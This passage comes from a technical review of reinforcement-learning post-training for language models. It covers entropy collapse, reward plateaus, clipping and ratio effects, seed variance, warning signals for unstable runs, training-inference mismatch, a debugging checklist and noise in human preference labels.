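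*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the equal-reward case. Each update is zero on average, but the policy's entropy still falls on average over many updates, which is one route to entropy collapse. The proof requires entropy to be a concave function of the parameters along the path of each update. In the two-behaviour policy, this holds when p is between about 0.18 and 0.82. Entropy falls even if every response gets a reward of −1, because a random step away from an even split reduces variety in either direction. The paper's experiment with this reward produced the occasional sharp drops in entropy that the theory predicts.

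The same work suggests that a good baseline removes much of the problem. When all responses to a prompt have equal rewards, GRPO's advantages are zero, so that prompt causes no random drift. In an ablation, Huang, Yan and colleagues found that entropy fell less with methods of this kind than without them, although final training rewards were similar.

### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

The two-behaviour policy also shows why a reward curve can stay flat for a long time and then shoot up. Gradient ascent changes θ at the rate of the expected push, Δ × p(1 − p). A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, because that is the slope of the sigmoid. Multiplying the two gives

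dp/dt = p²(1 − p)² × Δ.

A rare behaviour has two disadvantages. It seldom turns up in the samples, and when θ does move, a small probability moves less than a middling one. The growth is about 640 times faster at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.01. Solving the equation with Δ = 1 gives these times, in arbitrary units:

| Probability of A | Rate of change | Time since p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 |
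| 0.05 | 0.0023 | 83 |
| 0.10 | 0.0081 | 95 |
| 0.50 | 0.0625 | 108 |
| 0.90 | 0.0081 | 121 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 216 |

Going from 1% to 10% takes 95 units, while going from 10% to 90% takes only 27. A policy that starts at 0.1% needs about 1,013 units to reach 50%. On a reward curve, this looks like a run that has failed and then suddenly starts working, although the learning rule stays the same throughout.

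Chance matters most during the flat stretch. At p = 0.01, a batch of 128 samples has a 28% probability of containing no example of A. Two runs with the same settings can therefore start improving rapidly at quite different times.

Real training departs from this equation in several ways. GRPO divides by the reward spread, which cuts the factor of 640 to about 127 when groups are large. With groups of eight, 92% of groups contain no A at p = 0.01 and contribute nothing to the update. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. A language model also learns many behaviours at once, each with its own starting probability, so their separate jumps can blend into a smooth rise. Khatri and colleagues saw the mean reward rise almost linearly over roughly the first 1,000 steps, with no flat start.

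A flat start is more likely when most prompts depend on the same rare behaviour. *WinDOM* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to locate buttons and other elements on a computer screen. GRPO failed when applied directly to the base model. Responses that the grader could not parse dominated the early reward, and accuracy never passed 30%. The runs that worked began with a short stage of supervised training, but a policy trained to saturation on the supervised examples did not recover however long GRPO continued. That fits the bottom row of the table, where p changes slowly because the alternative has become rare, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

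### Reusing responses after the policy has changed

The policy gradient is an average over responses from the current policy, but after the first update on a batch, the responses come from an older policy. This happens even in a single pass over the batch if the code splits it into smaller pieces and updates the policy after each one.

An exact correction would weight each response by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This is impractical for long responses. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the weight is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, and that one response would dominate the batch's gradient. PPO and GRPO instead give each token its own ratio, here 1.01. This reduces noise but ignores how likely the new policy is to produce the preceding tokens, so the gradient is only approximate and becomes less accurate as the new policy moves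 away from the old one.

Clipping only partly limits the damage. A clipped token's probability can still move further because updates from other tokens change the same parameters. For a token with a negative advantage, clipping sets no upper bound on the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If updates from other tokens have raised its probability from 0.01 to 0.10, the ratio is 10 and its own update is weighted ten times as heavily as it was at first. This update correctly lowers the token's probability, but updates of that size can be destabilising. For a token with a positive advantage, the usual upper bound of 1.2 stops its own updates from raising its probability past 0.012 if it started at 0.01, or past 0.6 if it started at 0.5. This further slows the learning of rare behaviours.

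All of this depends on the ratio being exactly 1 before the first update. Huang and colleagues switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it makes the same token's probability differ from one calculation to the next. Numerical mismatches between the software that samples responses and the software that trains the model on them also distort the ratios.

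Learning rate, batch size and the number of passes are hard to tune separately, and a short calculation for plain gradient ascent shows why. Let η be the learning rate, K the number of passes over each batch, N the number of responses in it, g the true gradient and σ the noise from one response. One batch moves the policy by ηKg in the right direction and by about ηKσ/√N at random. K multiplies the random part in full, since each pass repeats the same sampling error. Covering a distance D takes D/(ηKg) batches, whose errors are independent, so the total random movement is

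σ × √( D η K / (g N) ).

Doubling either the learning rate or the number of passes makes the path about 41% noisier, and doubling the batch size compensates. PPO follows this rule only roughly. Lambert cites a 2021 result that clipping ties the batch size to the effective step size, so changing the learning rate can't fully make up for a different batch size. For PPO, he gives typical ranges of two to six passes and learning rates of one to five millionths, and he considers the responses too stale after about six passes.

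Training is more sensitive to its settings under some loss functions than others. Khatri and colleagues found that widening the upper clipping bound of DAPO first raised and then lowered the ceiling of the reward curve. CISPO, which caps the ratio but lets every token keep contributing, gave nearly the same results with caps of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO was insensitive to small changes in its clipping range, but only after they had found the right order of magnitude, which was more than ten times the published value. The fitted ceiling also rose with batch size, from 0.605 at 512 to 0.610 at 768 and 0.645 at 2,048, though only the last increase exceeds their error margin of 0.02. Letting the trainer run up to eight steps ahead of the machines generating responses, which makes the responses staler, worked as well as letting it run up to four steps ahead.

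### How much repeated runs differ

A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the order of the data. In 2024, Huang and colleagues trained with four seeds at each of three model sizes and reported the runs that failed. Their reward models, which learn by supervised training, had nearly the same accuracy across seeds, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. PPO was less consistent at the smallest size, where two of the four policies produced summaries without spaces. The same four seeds were used at every stage, so the PPO runs probably also differed in their reward models. Small differences in which flaws a reward model fails to penalize may matter more than its accuracy suggests.

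More recent runs have mostly agreed with each other to within a point or two. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of training on programming problems, used three seeds per setting and reports standard deviations in pass rate of up to about 0.5 points for a model with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 points for one with 7 billion. In *DAGent* (2026), which trained research agents with three seeds, the standard deviation was below 1.6 points on all three benchmarks. Three near-identical runs in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) differed by about 1.6 points on tasks like the training tasks and 2.0 points on others.

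Some of that spread comes from evaluation rather than training. *OpenThoughts-Agent* evaluated one of its models twice and attributed most of the variation on individual benchmarks to the evaluation. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the evaluation seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The deviations were largest on mathematics competitions with 30 or 40 problems, where one more correct answer adds about 3 points.

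The most direct comparison with supervised fine-tuning shows almost no difference in how much results vary between seeds. *SD-Search* (2026) retrained three question-answering systems with five seeds each. The two that used reinforcement learning scored 0.428 and 0.404 on average, each with a standard deviation of 0.008, and the supervised one scored 0.429 with a standard deviation of 0.007. A standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain by about a third, so this difference is too small to support the paper's description of the supervised system as slightly more stable. Supervised runs can also vary considerably. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed of an apparently supervised fine-tune produced variation about twice as large as the sampling error that researchers usually report.

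Many claimed improvements are no bigger than one point, so a spread of that size is still enough to reverse a conclusion. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant called Cue-GRPO on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. On single attempts, the variant leads by 1.0 point (8.6% to 7.6%) with the main experiment's seed, but trails by 0.1 and 0.5 points with the other two. When the model gets 256 attempts per problem, the variant leads with all three seeds, by 4.4, 3.4 and 2.3 points.

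Measures of how a model behaves can vary more between runs than accuracy does. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how far a model's decisions depend on its written reasoning after training that rewarded either accuracy or faithful reasoning. Three runs with the accuracy reward gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and three with the faithfulness reward gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The averages differ by 0.056, but runs with the accuracy reward differ by as much as 0.180, so comparing one run of each reward could have shown an effect in either direction.

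### Recipes that train stably

The evidence that volatility comes mostly from poor recipes is limited to a few long runs. He and colleagues trained two reasoning models of 1.5 billion parameters for 4,380 and 3,440 steps, using plain GRPO with the same fixed settings for both. Each step used 256 prompts with eight responses each, with a constant learning rate of one millionth and no KL penalty. The only measure they added for stability was a higher upper clipping bound, 1.28. The first model's average reward rose from about −0.6 to +0.4, noisily but without long plateaus or sudden drops.

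Khatri and colleagues got further, with a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Their baseline trained for about 3,500 GPU-hours before it became unstable. Adjusting DAPO's clipping bound extended this to 5,000, a fix for numerical precision to 6,000, and CISPO to 7,000. Only the combination of these and other changes kept training stable for longer. When they removed components from the final recipe one at a time, each reduced version still trained for 16,000 GPU-hours and reached about the same ceiling. No single component was necessary for this stability, as one would expect if several sources of noise and error contribute and a run can tolerate some of them.

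These results show that long training can be steady and doesn't have to end in collapse, but they are weaker evidence that a new team can expect this. Khatri and colleagues needed a very large study to find their recipe, and He and colleagues report only one run per model. Their first model beat a competitor trained in nine stages by 1.8 points and their second beat another by 0.5, margins that a change of seed might erase. Their recipe was also sensitive to two additions that many teams would consider harmless, an explicit penalty for long responses and a more robust grader. Both appeared to make results worse by reducing exploration.

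## Signals that warn of an unstable run

A training run logs many numbers besides the average reward, and some of them change when a breakdown begins. Zheng and colleagues showed this in a classic 2023 experiment that used plain PPO to train a Chinese-language assistant with 7 billion parameters. The policy had already learned from a million examples of instructions and conversations. The prompts for reinforcement learning came from 20,000 queries on helpfulness and 8,000 on harmlessness, and each step sampled 128 responses.

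The reward rose and the loss converged smoothly, but human and GPT-4 evaluators did not judge the higher-scoring responses to be better. When the reward and the evaluations diverged, three other measurements changed markedly: the KL divergence from the reference model rose, the responses became longer, and their perplexity fell.

This setup is now partly outdated, since many newer runs have neither a critic nor a learned reward model. The failure was also closer to over-optimisation than to instability. But the three measurements also work with newer methods, because they require only the policy, its responses and a reference model.

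### Perplexity and response length

Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp( −average log-probability per token ).

Zheng and colleagues measured the policy's perplexity on its own responses. A model that is certain of every token has a perplexity of 1, and one that gives the typical token a probability of 0.67 has a perplexity of 1.5. The policy's perplexity fell because it had learned patterns that the reward model scored too highly and was producing them with growing confidence.

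The reward model's errors suggest why the responses also grew longer. Zheng and colleagues examined the test pairs where its scores conflicted most strongly with the human annotators' choices. In the Chinese pairs, the response it scored higher was notably longer and, to some extent, contained made-up facts.

Neither signal is reliable early in a run, so it is more important to check whether the curves level off later. Zheng and colleagues tried many modifications of PPO, and in all of them length and perplexity changed in the same way at first, even in the runs that stayed stable. Some settings looked stable for a while, but their curves kept rising steadily, which the researchers took as a sign of later collapse.

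Responses can also grow longer because of the loss function. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about runs on one or a few GPUs, describes responses that kept getting longer after accuracy had stopped improving. Verma blames a loss averaged over all tokens, in which a correct answer of 1,000 tokens counts twice as much as one of 500. Longer answers can be an improvement, though, on problems that need more reasoning.

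The mean length can mislead too. If 90% of responses have 500 tokens and 10% reach the limit of 8,192, the mean is 1,269, although the typical response hasn't changed. The median and the share of responses that hit the limit show more clearly whether most responses have grown longer or only a few have run to the limit.

### KL divergence

Training code may log the policy's KL divergence from the version that generated the current batch, in addition to its divergence from the reference model. A sudden jump in divergence from the earlier version suggests that an update was too large, while a steady climb in divergence from the reference model suggests that the policy is moving toward outputs that the reward model may score unreliably.

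The measured drift depends on whether the code sums or averages it across tokens. If the drift stays at 0.1 nats per token but responses grow from 100 to 200 tokens, the sum doubles from 10 to 20 nats while the average stays the same.

The choice of estimator matters as well. For tokens sampled from the old policy, two common estimators use PPO's probability ratio ρ:

K1 = −log ρ and K3 = (ρ − 1) − log ρ.

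K1 can be negative, so opposite changes cancel. If one token has a ratio of 1.25 and another has 0.8, the K1 terms are −0.223 and +0.223, which add up to zero. The K3 terms are 0.027 and 0.023, which add up to 0.05, so the change is still visible in the sum.

The usefulness of KL divergence as a warning signal depends on the choice of reference model. If a developer replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy, the divergence drops to nearly zero, although the policy is as far from its starting point as before.

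### Reward spread and groups without a gradient

Reward spread, the standard deviation of rewards among responses to the same prompt, matters more for learning than the mean does. With the mean as the baseline, the gradient for a single parameter θ is the covariance between the reward and ∂log π/∂θ. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

|∂J/∂θ| ≤ SD(r) × SD(∂log π/∂θ).

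If every response to a prompt scores 0.9, the right-hand side is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. It can learn from a prompt where half the responses score 0.1 and half score 0.3, even though the mean is much lower.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that learning is slow when a reward model's scores vary little across the policy's responses, however accurately the scores rank them. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be worse for training than a less accurate one whose scores vary more. The variance depends on which responses the policy writes, so a reward model that works well for one policy may work badly for another.

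In GRPO, a small but nonzero spread of rewards within a group causes a different problem. GRPO divides by the spread, so the size of the gap between rewards no longer matters. If a noisy reward model scores seven responses 0.500 and one 0.501, the group still contributes a full-sized update in what may be a random direction.

Groups with identical rewards, and so no gradient, are common when the pass rate is high. If each of G responses passes independently with probability p, the chance of a unanimous group is

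p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With eight responses per prompt, the chance that a group is unanimous (all pass or all fail) is 0.8% at a pass rate of 0.5, 43% at 0.9 and 92% at 0.99. In a batch of 64 prompts that each have a pass rate of 0.9, only about 36 groups contribute to the update on average. Doubling the group size to 16 cuts the share of unanimous groups at that pass rate to 19%.

Verma calls the severe form of this problem advantage collapse. The reward spread goes to zero and the gradient norm drops sharply, even though the average reward may look acceptable. The suggested remedies are to use groups of at least 16, filter out prompts that are too easy or too hard, and give partial credit.

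The standard deviation of reward over a whole batch can hide a lack of spread within groups. If rewards are 0 or 1 and a policy always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest, the batch standard deviation is 0.5, even though every group is unanimous, meaning all its responses get the same reward. Logging the average spread within groups and the share of unanimous groups is safer. A policy that has mastered its training prompts will also produce many unanimous groups, so they are not a fault in themselves.

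### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. At one position it is

H = −Σ p(token) × log p(token),

and training code averages it over all positions. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. When the policy samples from its unmodified probabilities, the logarithm of its perplexity on its own responses estimates the same average, so the two curves mostly duplicate each other. An entropy of 0.4 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.5.

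In entropy collapse, the policy puts nearly all its probability on one way of responding. The responses in a group become alike and earn the same reward, so the gradient disappears and no reward signal remains that could restore variety. Random drift can start this process, and so can reinforcing whatever the policy already does most. Verma attributes the collapse to PPO's usual clipping range, which limits how much an update can raise the probability of good but rare tokens.

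Some loss of entropy is normal during learning. If a policy goes from choosing the better of two behaviours half the time to choosing it 90% of the time, the entropy of that choice falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats. A fall in entropy is worrying if the pass rate has stopped rising while many problems remain unsolved.

Low average entropy doesn't prove that the policy's outputs have lost their variety. If the policy is certain of nine tokens in ten and evenly divided between two options for the tenth, its entropy averages only 0.07 nats per token, but a 500-token answer still contains 50 choices between equally likely tokens.

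### An oversized update followed by silence

In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) recorded a complete breakdown with most of these signals. They trained models on open-ended questions with no answer key. In one version of their method, the model searched for information about each question and wrote a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A judge model decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the share met. After a round of GRPO on 1,000 prompts, the updated model wrote the rubrics for the next round.

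The researchers stopped training their chosen models after two or three rounds. As a stress test, they then continued to five rounds with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on three research benchmarks | 50.8 | 51.3 | 51.1 | 22.7 | No usable model |
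| Average training reward | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| KL loss at the end | 0.310 | 0.094 | 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.055 |
| Lowest entropy | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Gradient norm late in the round | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.004 |
| Share of rewards at 0 or at least 0.99 | 0.096 | 0.054 | 0.195 | 0.249 | 0.767 |

Round 5 failed in two phases. At step 20, the policy loss spiked and a single oversized update pushed the policy far from where it had been. The KL loss peaked at 0.742, about nine times the maximum in round 4. From step 21 to 70, the policy loss was exactly zero and the gradient norm was about 0.003, down from about 0.15 before the crash. The KL penalty slowly pulled the policy back towards the reference model, but the policy learned nothing more about the task.

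The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector. A spike can mean that an unusual batch or a few extreme tokens dominate the update, while a value near zero means that the policy has almost nothing to learn from. The size of the actual step differs from the norm because the Adam optimiser rescales gradients and many codebases also cap their norm. In GRPO, the gradient norm is more informative than the policy loss, which is often near zero even in a healthy run because the advantages in each group average zero.

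According to Mei and colleagues, the gradient disappeared because all four responses to a prompt were nearly identical. The entropy figures fit this explanation poorly. Entropy at the end of round 5 was 1.27 nats, slightly above the 1.20 of the best round, which suggests that the policy's wording still varied a lot. The gradient would also disappear if the responses differed but all scored zero.

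KL divergence was misleading twice. Its final value fell from round to round because each round started from the previous round's model, and this continued in round 4 even as the benchmark score collapsed. In round 5, KL fell again after the crash, which could be mistaken for convergence. The gradient norm also failed to signal the collapse in round 4, staying near its earlier level while the benchmark score fell by more than half.

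Mei and colleagues recommend tracking polarisation, the last row of the table, and stopping the run if it exceeds the larger of 0.15 and twice the previous round's value. On the 30-billion-parameter model, this rule gives a warning at round 3, one round before the collapse. They report that it also works on a 14-billion-parameter model, but their figures don't support this, because polarisation there rose 2.4-fold from 0.026 to about 0.06, well below 0.15. The measure is also useless with a grader that gives only 0 or 1, since every reward is then at an extreme.

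A second suggested alarm goes off when entropy falls below 0.70. Based on the table, it would have gone off in every round except round 4, when the benchmark score collapsed.

### Probability ratios and clip fraction

The clip fraction is the share of tokens whose probability ratio is outside the clipping range. A rising clip fraction means updates are moving the policy far from the one that generated the batch, which makes the gradient less accurate and discards part of the data.

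The mean ratio is almost useless as a warning. For tokens drawn from the old policy, its expected value is

Σ π_old × (π_new / π_old) = Σ π_new = 1,

however far apart the two policies are. The maximum and the spread of the ratios are more informative. A run that makes only one update per batch should always have a clip fraction of zero, since no ratio has yet moved from 1.

The normal share of tokens outside the clipping range differs greatly between algorithms. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*. With clipping by token, between 0.1% and 0.4% of tokens fell outside the range. With GSPO, which clips whole responses, the share was 15% early on and 9% after 400 updates, so 15% is ordinary for GSPO but would be alarming with clipping by token.

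Mixture-of-experts models are more prone to extreme ratios. Verma reports that about 10% of the chosen experts change between the old and new policies, so a token's old and new probabilities may come from different sub-networks. Verma says the largest ratios then grow, the upper clip fraction approaches 1 and the gradients become invalid numbers, usually in under 50 steps. The token-clipped runs of Dong and colleagues lasted for hundreds of updates, so this failure is not inevitable.

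### Critic loss

PPO has one more signal, the critic's mean squared error in predicting returns. If this error is large, the advantages are noisy or biased. However, the error also depends on how much the returns vary. A better measure is the explained variance,

1 − Var(return − prediction) / Var(return).

A falling critic loss can be a symptom of collapse. Suppose returns have a variance of 1.0 and the critic's loss is 0.5, with no overall bias in its predictions. The critic then explains half the variance. Later the policy collapses to one kind of response, and the variance of the returns and the critic's loss both drop to 0.04. The loss has fallen by 92%, but the critic now explains none of the variance.

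### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Developers usually run two copies of the policy. An inference engine such as vLLM, built for speed, generates the responses, and a training engine computes the gradients. Both load the same parameters, but they often assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This training-inference mismatch means the policy learns from responses sampled from a slightly different distribution than the one the training engine computes.

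The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits gets 100 from (100 + 0.4) + 0.4, but 101 from 100 + (0.4 + 0.4). The two engines add numbers in different orders and use different low-level code, so small rounding errors build up through the layers. In mixture-of-experts models, a small difference can also change which experts process a token, which may change the resulting probabilities a lot.

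*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that mismatch can cause a collapse. Its researchers built an inference engine, VeXact, whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit, and trained the same models with it and with vLLM. With vLLM, the average disagreement per token was small, but the largest log-probability differences were close to 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

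In one pair of runs, researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics with a simple policy-gradient method, without clipping or repeated updates. The runs differed only in their engine, vLLM or VeXact. The vLLM run improved until step 280 and then declined. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its accuracy on held-out competition problems fell from 29% to 7%. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a reward of 0.753 and an accuracy of 53%, so the mismatch is the likely cause of the decline. The researchers found similar effects with two small dense models and, in the GRPO experiments, with three seeds. Nearly all their experiments were on mathematics, so it is less clear how serious the problem is elsewhere.

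The GRPO experiments also show that other signals can lag behind the reward. With VeXact, the training reward of a 1.7-billion-parameter model stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after about step 1,665. The vLLM run's KL estimates stayed close to those of the VeXact run for the first 700 steps, and its gradient norm spiked after the reward had begun to fall.

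KL did not reveal the problem in this run because the training engine recalculated the old policy's probabilities. Both halves of the ratio therefore came from the training engine, so the ratio did not include the disagreement with vLLM. Another run used the probabilities that vLLM had recorded, which did include it. The KL estimates then rose noticeably, but including the mismatch in the ratio did not correct it, and the reward still fell to about 0.4, without loss spikes of similar size.

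Comparing the two engines on the same tokens before any update gives a more direct signal. Dong and colleagues divide the training engine's probability for each token by the inference engine's, then compute the standard deviation of this ratio over all tokens in a step. They describe growth in this number as one of the main signals for monitoring mixture-of-experts models. It has a good chance of giving an early warning, because it measures a possible cause of the collapse before the collapse appears in the reward.

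It is odd that the mismatch grows at all, since the engines' code doesn't change during training. Dong and colleagues explain the growth as a bias in the objective. Let X be a token's contribution to the intended objective, and k its training probability divided by its inference probability. Because the inference engine chooses the tokens, the policy actually maximises approximately

J + Σ Cov(X, 1/k).

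The extra term can reward parameter changes that make the engines disagree in particular ways. In support of this, the mismatch grew more slowly when the researchers corrected the objective for it, even though the correction does not make the engines agree. The mismatch grew faster with tighter token-level clipping, and GSPO showed no such growth. The clipping result is a correlation across a few settings, but it is a reason to be cautious about tightening the clipping range whenever a run looks unstable.

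### Correcting the mismatch

The textbook correction multiplies each token's gradient by k. This is correct on average for each token given the text before it, but a few tokens with huge ratios can dominate an update. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate two things that affect the ratio. If p is the training engine's probability and the token's odds are d times as high in the training engine as in the inference engine, then

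k = p + (1 − p) × d.

With d = 3, the ratio is 2.8 for a token with p = 0.1 but only 1.02 for a token with p = 0.99. This makes the ratio's standard deviation harder to interpret as a warning. It can rise because the policy has become less confident, even if the engines disagree no more than before, and a collapse in entropy can hide growing disagreement.

Yu and colleagues propose a cap on k that is tighter for confident tokens. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics problems, with three seeds per method, and tested them on five benchmarks. The table compares their method, CIS, with IcePop, an earlier method that ignores tokens whose ratio is outside a fixed interval. It shows average accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over seeds.

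| Model | Before training | No correction | IcePop | CIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 28.93 | 30.99 ± 0.22 | 34.18 ± 0.55 | 34.78 ± 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.21 | 35.83 ± 1.08 | 36.73 ± 0.73 | 37.16 ± 0.73 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.84 | 68.26 ± 0.27 | 68.99 ± 0.51 | 69.88 ± 0.55 |

Correction clearly helped the first model and probably helped the others. The uncorrected runs did not collapse on average, so a mismatch doesn't always ruin a run. The advantage of CIS over IcePop is less certain. On the first model, CIS scored 34.78 at the researchers' chosen threshold. At the other positive thresholds they tried, it scored between 32.53 and 34.08, always slightly below IcePop.

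A poor correction can be much worse than none. When Yu and colleagues capped the ratio at 1.13 for all tokens, the first model's average fell to 8.88%, far below its accuracy before training. The damage was not visible in the share of corrected tokens, which was 4.3% with this cap and 3.8% with CIS. In the VeXact experiments, the best results came from capping the ratios of individual tokens and discarding responses whose total mismatch was too large. Training with this combination closely followed the run without mismatch.

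### Alarm levels from one practitioner

Few sources give figures for when to worry. Verma's are among the most detailed, but they come from one author's runs on small budgets.

| Failure | What Verma saw | When |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong clipping range for GSPO | Gradient norm around 1 million, invalid loss | First step |
| Entropy collapse | Entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05, reward spread falls to zero, KL spikes | Steps 20–50 |
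| Advantage collapse | Unanimous groups, gradient norm crashes | Steps 30–80 |
| Length growth | Median length rises while accuracy stays flat | Steps 100–200 |
| Late collapse | About 80 steps of stable training, then a sudden failure | Steps 80–200 |

The late collapse offers the most useful warning because entropy was already falling while the run still looked healthy, leaving tens of steps to act. Verma attributes the collapse to a learning rate that stayed at its peak while the policy became more certain, and recommends lowering the rate over time and stopping automatically if entropy falls too far. However, a constant rate alone is not enough to cause a collapse, since He and colleagues used one in their long, steady runs.

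Warning levels don't transfer well between projects. Verma gives an entropy of 0.05 for a collapse, while Mei and colleagues set their alarm at 0.70. Step counts depend on batch size, learning rate and task. A developer can set better limits from a few healthy runs of the same recipe, for example by flagging values well outside their range.

### What to check when the reward crashes

The order below starts with the checks that are cheap and can rule out the most.

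1. **Score old responses again.** Take saved responses from before the crash and run them through the current reward code. If their scores have dropped too, the fault is in the grader, the answer key or the test server. If they haven't, run the last good checkpoint on the current prompts. A low score there means that the prompts have become harder.

2. **Read a sample of new responses.** Look for repetition, broken formatting and answers in a form that the grader can't parse. Check how many responses hit the length limit, since a cut-off answer usually scores as wrong.

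3. **Look at the steps just before the fall.** A spike in the gradient norm, the largest probability ratio or the KL divergence between successive policies suggests an oversized update. If the crash came in the first few steps, check the settings first, as Verma advises for any instant and total failure.

4. **Compare reward spread with entropy.** Unanimous groups with very low entropy suggest that the policy has settled on one response. Unanimous groups with normal entropy suggest that varied responses are all failing, or all passing.

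5. **Compare the two engines.** Compute both engines' probabilities for the same tokens with the same parameters, and see whether the gap has grown since the start. This is especially important if the reward declined slowly with no spike, or if the model is a mixture of experts. A short rerun with matching engines is a stronger test.

6. **Check the critic, if there is one.** Use the explained variance, not the loss alone.

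7. **Restart from before the first abnormal signal.** The policy may already have been damaged when the reward began to fall, so the last checkpoint with a good reward may be too late. Repeat the run once without changes to see whether the crash was a matter of chance. If it fails again, change one setting at a time.

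## How errors in human preference labels reach the model

A model can learn the wrong behaviour even in a stable training run if the labels behind its reward are wrong. Random errors are equally likely to favour either response, as when a tired labeller clicks the wrong button. Systematic errors favour a particular kind of response, such as the longer answer when labellers are in a hurry. Two careful labellers can also disagree without either making an error, because they want different things from a response. A preference dataset usually records only which response won, so it doesn't distinguish these three cases, even though they affect the reward model and the policy differently.

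### How often annotators agree

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) quotes two agreement rates from early RLHF projects. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63%. Two people choosing at random would agree on 50%.

These figures do not translate directly into error rates. Suppose every pair has a right answer and two labellers miss it independently, each with probability e. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

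(1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e).

Agreement of 72.6% then means an error rate of 16%, and 63% means 25%. But if Anthropic's researchers were always right, the crowd workers were wrong 37% of the time. The labellers may also have disagreed without anyone making a mistake. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller prefers the better of two responses whose scores differ by one point with probability 0.73, so two labellers agree 0.73² + 0.27² = 61% of the time.

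OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) gives some idea of how much disagreement careful labelling can remove. Labellers picked the best of four texts, so they would agree 25% of the time by chance. On summaries of Reddit posts, two of the researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time, two hired labellers agreed 46% of the time, and a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time. The labellers may have shared a bias, since they agreed more with each other than with the researchers, but the evidence is weak because the 38% figure has a margin of error of about 5 points.

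Newer datasets show similar disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.27 for the dataset MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In 24% of HelpSteer2's pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Agreement also depends on who the annotators are. In a test on 209 items in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), GPT-4 agreed with trained internal annotators 64% of the time and with people hired from the public 44% of the time. Each could choose either response or call a tie.

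Individual annotators are not consistent either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the typical annotator, not just a few careless ones, routinely scored similar prompts at least 15 points apart.

### Estimates of wrong labels in one dataset

Researchers have probably audited HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of answers compared for helpfulness or harmlessness, more than any other preference dataset. Estimates of the share of its labels that are wrong range from 2% to 39% (Wang and colleagues; *RLTHF*, 2025; Pan, Yang and colleagues, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, 2026; *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, 2026).

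| Source | Suspect share | Method |
|---|---|---|
| *First-Order In-Context Shapley* | 2.2% of test pairs | A language model reviewed the 450 most suspicious of 8,552 pairs and confirmed 191 errors |
| Wang and colleagues | About 25% of training pairs | Ten reward models, on average, scored the rejected response higher |
| *RLTHF* | 25% of pairs | A trained model scored the rejected response higher |
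| Pan and colleagues | 39% of samples | Cleanlab, a program that flags labels in conflict with a model's predictions |

The lowest figure is a lower bound, because the reviewing model did not check the other 8,102 pairs. It also depends on the reviewer, since a majority of three models confirmed only 118 errors. The highest figure probably doesn't measure how often comparisons are mislabeled, because Pan and colleagues seem to have judged each response alone. They count 321,600 samples, twice the number of training pairs. A single response often gives little indication of whether it was preferred, and guessing would conflict with half the labels. The same problem may explain their estimate of 48% for SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers. Their estimates for three other datasets are between 1.4% and 6.1%.

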